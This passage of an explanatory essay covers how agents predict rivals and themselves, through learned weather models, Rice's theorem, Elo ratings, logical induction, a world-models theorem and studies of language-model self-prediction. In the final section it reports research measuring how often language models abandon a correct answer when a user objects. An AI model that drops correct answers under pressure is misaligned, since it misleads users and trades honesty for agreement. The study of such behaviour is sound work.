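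These models are less reliable in conditions that their training data don't cover. In a 2025 study, Qiang Sun and colleagues removed all the strong tropical cyclones from a learned model's training data. When tested on the strongest cyclones, the model forecast much weaker storms. It did better if the training data still included strong cyclones from another ocean, so it could apply what it had learned in one region to another, but it couldn't predict storms stronger than any in its training data. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found in the same year that ECMWF's physical model still forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind more accurately than the leading learned models.

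A physical model has an advantage over a learned one because its main equations also hold for weather that has never occurred. A learned model has no such guarantee, and its output may not show that conditions have become unfamiliar. It also needs a large number of examples. A rival agent provides far fewer than the atmosphere does, and it can deliberately do something it has never done before.

### Proof and Rice's theorem

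The thermostat's rules are enough to prove that the room stays between 19 and 21 degrees, but not what the temperature will be at noon. The same kind of proof works for programs. A program never exceeds a limit if it starts within the limit and no step can take it from inside to outside. Suppose a program stores a whole number from 1 to 100. At each step it doubles the number if it is 50 or less, and otherwise subtracts 37. Doubling gives at most 100 and subtracting gives at most 63, so the number never exceeds 100.

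The hard part is often finding the right property to prove. A counter that starts at 0 and goes up by 2 will never show 7. To prove this, one has to notice that the counter always shows an even number. "The counter doesn't show 7" can't serve as the basis of the proof, because it is also true of a counter showing 5, which would show 7 next. For real software, this can take years. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves as its specification requires. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of code, and it still had to assume that the hardware works.

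Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, rules out a general method for questions of this kind, just as it rules out a general test for worlds that can simulate themselves. Suppose that a tester could inspect any program and always report correctly whether it will ever output a number above 100. Someone who wanted to know whether a program *p* finishes on an input *x* could then do the following:

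1. Write a new program that runs *p* on *x* without outputting anything, and then outputs 101.
2. Give the new program to the tester.

The new program outputs a number above 100 exactly when *p* finishes, so the tester would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

The theorem still allows a method that sometimes returns "don't know" but is otherwise always right. An agent choosing its own tools can reject every program that such a method fails to verify. FairBot similarly defects against any opponent it can't prove will cooperate. But an agent can't reject a rival that is already there, so if it finds no proof, it has to predict the rival in some other way. The theorem also doesn't apply to questions about what a program does within a time limit. An agent can always answer these by running the program up to the limit, though this is still simulation.

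### Predicting the result from the goal

Sometimes an agent can predict a result without knowing the target's code or its next action, because it knows what the target wants and how good it is at getting it. Chess ratings work this way. If one player's Elo rating is *D* points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. Somebody who hardly knows the rules can therefore be nearly certain that a grandmaster will beat a beginner.

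The same person couldn't predict the grandmaster's moves. If they could, they would play as well as she does by making the moves they predicted. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named this idea after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had found that he couldn't write realistic characters much more intelligent than himself. Yudkowsky uses the name "Vinge's principle" for the claim that an agent building another agent usually has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the new agent will choose. The builder must therefore rely on more general knowledge, such as what the new agent is trying to achieve.

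This method predicts the outcome but not the steps that lead to it. It also depends on identifying the agent's goal correctly, since a grandmaster who has taken a bribe to lose will probably lose. It is least informative about a rival of equal ability, which is also among the hardest targets to simulate. When two players have the same rating, the rating formula gives each an expected score of one half.

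### Logical induction

An agent may have a rival's complete program but no time to finish running it. Standard probability theory doesn't help, because it requires an agent to be certain of everything that follows from what it accepts. For example, anyone certain of the rules of arithmetic would also have to be certain of the 87,653rd digit of π. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what programs will output, and improves those probabilities while a slower process looks for proofs.

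The algorithm treats probabilities as prices. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70 per cent. Traders buy and sell at these prices, using any strategy computable in polynomial time. The prices meet the logical induction criterion if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

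The algorithm finds such prices by simulating the traders. Each day it combines more of them into one large trader, gives less weight to those further down its list, and looks for prices at which the large trader can gain almost nothing. The trades and the prices depend on each other, so this is another fixed-point problem. It has a solution because the traders can only use strategies that react gradually to prices.

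Suppose a program takes one day to run on input 1, ten days on input 2, a hundred on input 3, and so on. It always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. If the market kept pricing the statement "the output will be 0, 1 or 2" at 90 cents or less for new inputs, a trader could buy a share, wait for the run to finish, collect $1 and start again. The trader would gain at least ten cents each time and never risk more than 90 cents, so its profits would have no limit. The criterion rules this out, so the prices must approach $1. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that, for all large enough *n*, the market gives the statement about input *n* a high probability by day *n*, although the run takes 10^(*n*−1) days.

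If there is no pattern that the traders can exploit, the prices settle on the right frequencies. For example, the market comes to assign a probability of about 10 per cent to a distant digit of π being 7, if such digits are hard to predict. It can also handle statements that contradict its own forecasts. If each day's statement is true only when its price that day is below 80 cents, the prices approach 80 cents so closely that no trader can profit from guessing whether they will be above or below it.

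The market also prices statements that nobody will ever prove or disprove. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) contrasts this market with a simpler one that pays only when a proof appears, and so predicts only whether a statement is provable. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a trader buys ten shares in one statement at 20 cents and ten in another at 30 cents, for $5 in total. If a proof then shows that at least one of the two statements is true, the twenty shares are together worth at least $10, even if nobody ever learns which one. Prices that allow such a profit again and again would violate the criterion.

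Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". Its guarantees hold only eventually, over an endless series of questions, so the price of any single statement today could be absurd. They also proved that no program can calculate, for every provable statement, how long its price will take to get close to $1 and stay there. If a program could, checking the price after that time would reveal which statements have no proof, because their prices would still be too low. A program could then decide which statements are provable, which is known to be impossible. Logical induction therefore provides neither certainty nor a general deadline for becoming accurate.

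### Why capable agents need a model of the world

Cannell claimed that intelligence is simulation. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved something weaker, that an agent which can achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of its environment. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees the current one. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. A goal can consist of up to *n* subgoals in sequence, and the agent achieves each goal with at least 1 − *δ* times the highest possible probability. Somebody who only observes which actions the agent chooses for different goals can then work out every transition probability *P* with an error of at most

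√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

The proof uses goals that offer a choice. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door with an unknown probability. The agent has to pull the lever 100 times, and at the start it must choose one of two goals: the door opens at most 30 times, or it opens more than 30 times. A competent agent chooses whichever is more likely, and its first action shows which one it chose. Repeating this with other numbers in place of 30 shows the number at which the agent's choice changes, which gives a rough estimate of how often the door opens.

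If *n* is 101 and *δ* is 0.1, the error in the estimated probability of a transition is at most 7.5 percentage points when the true probability is 50 per cent. When the true probability is 0.1 per cent, the limit is about 0.47 percentage points, nearly five times the probability. An agent can therefore be this competent without knowing that the rare transition ever happens. Richens and colleagues also tested their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, but the models recovered from their choices were accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

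The theorem requires much less than a full simulation. The model only has to give the approximate probability of each next state after each action, using whatever states the environment's description includes, and it can leave out rare events. The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain this information, but it doesn't show that the agent ever runs the model to plan ahead. An agent whose goals concern only the very next state may need no model at all. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise notes that a world model doesn't have to capture every aspect of the environment.

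The theorem's assumptions exclude many of the harder cases. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments the agent sees only in part and to agents that act at random. But the original proof assumes that the transition probabilities never change, and a rival that learns from the agent's actions can change them.

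### Whether language models can predict themselves

An agent with a good model of its world may still predict itself badly. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked twelve versions of language models how they would behave, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected, and then measured what they did. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, the correlation between their predictions and their behaviour was only 0.24. Their answers about AI agents in general matched their behaviour slightly better, with a correlation of 0.28, and what the other models had said about themselves matched it better still, at 0.35. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that a model trained on examples of another model's behaviour predicted that behaviour as well as the other model did after the same training. But in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*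 (2026), models' explanations of their own answers were more useful for predicting their behaviour than explanations by other models. An earlier experiment by Felix Binder and colleagues also found that models predict their own behaviour better than other models can. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), other researchers have since argued that this is simply because models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and each model is most similar to itself.
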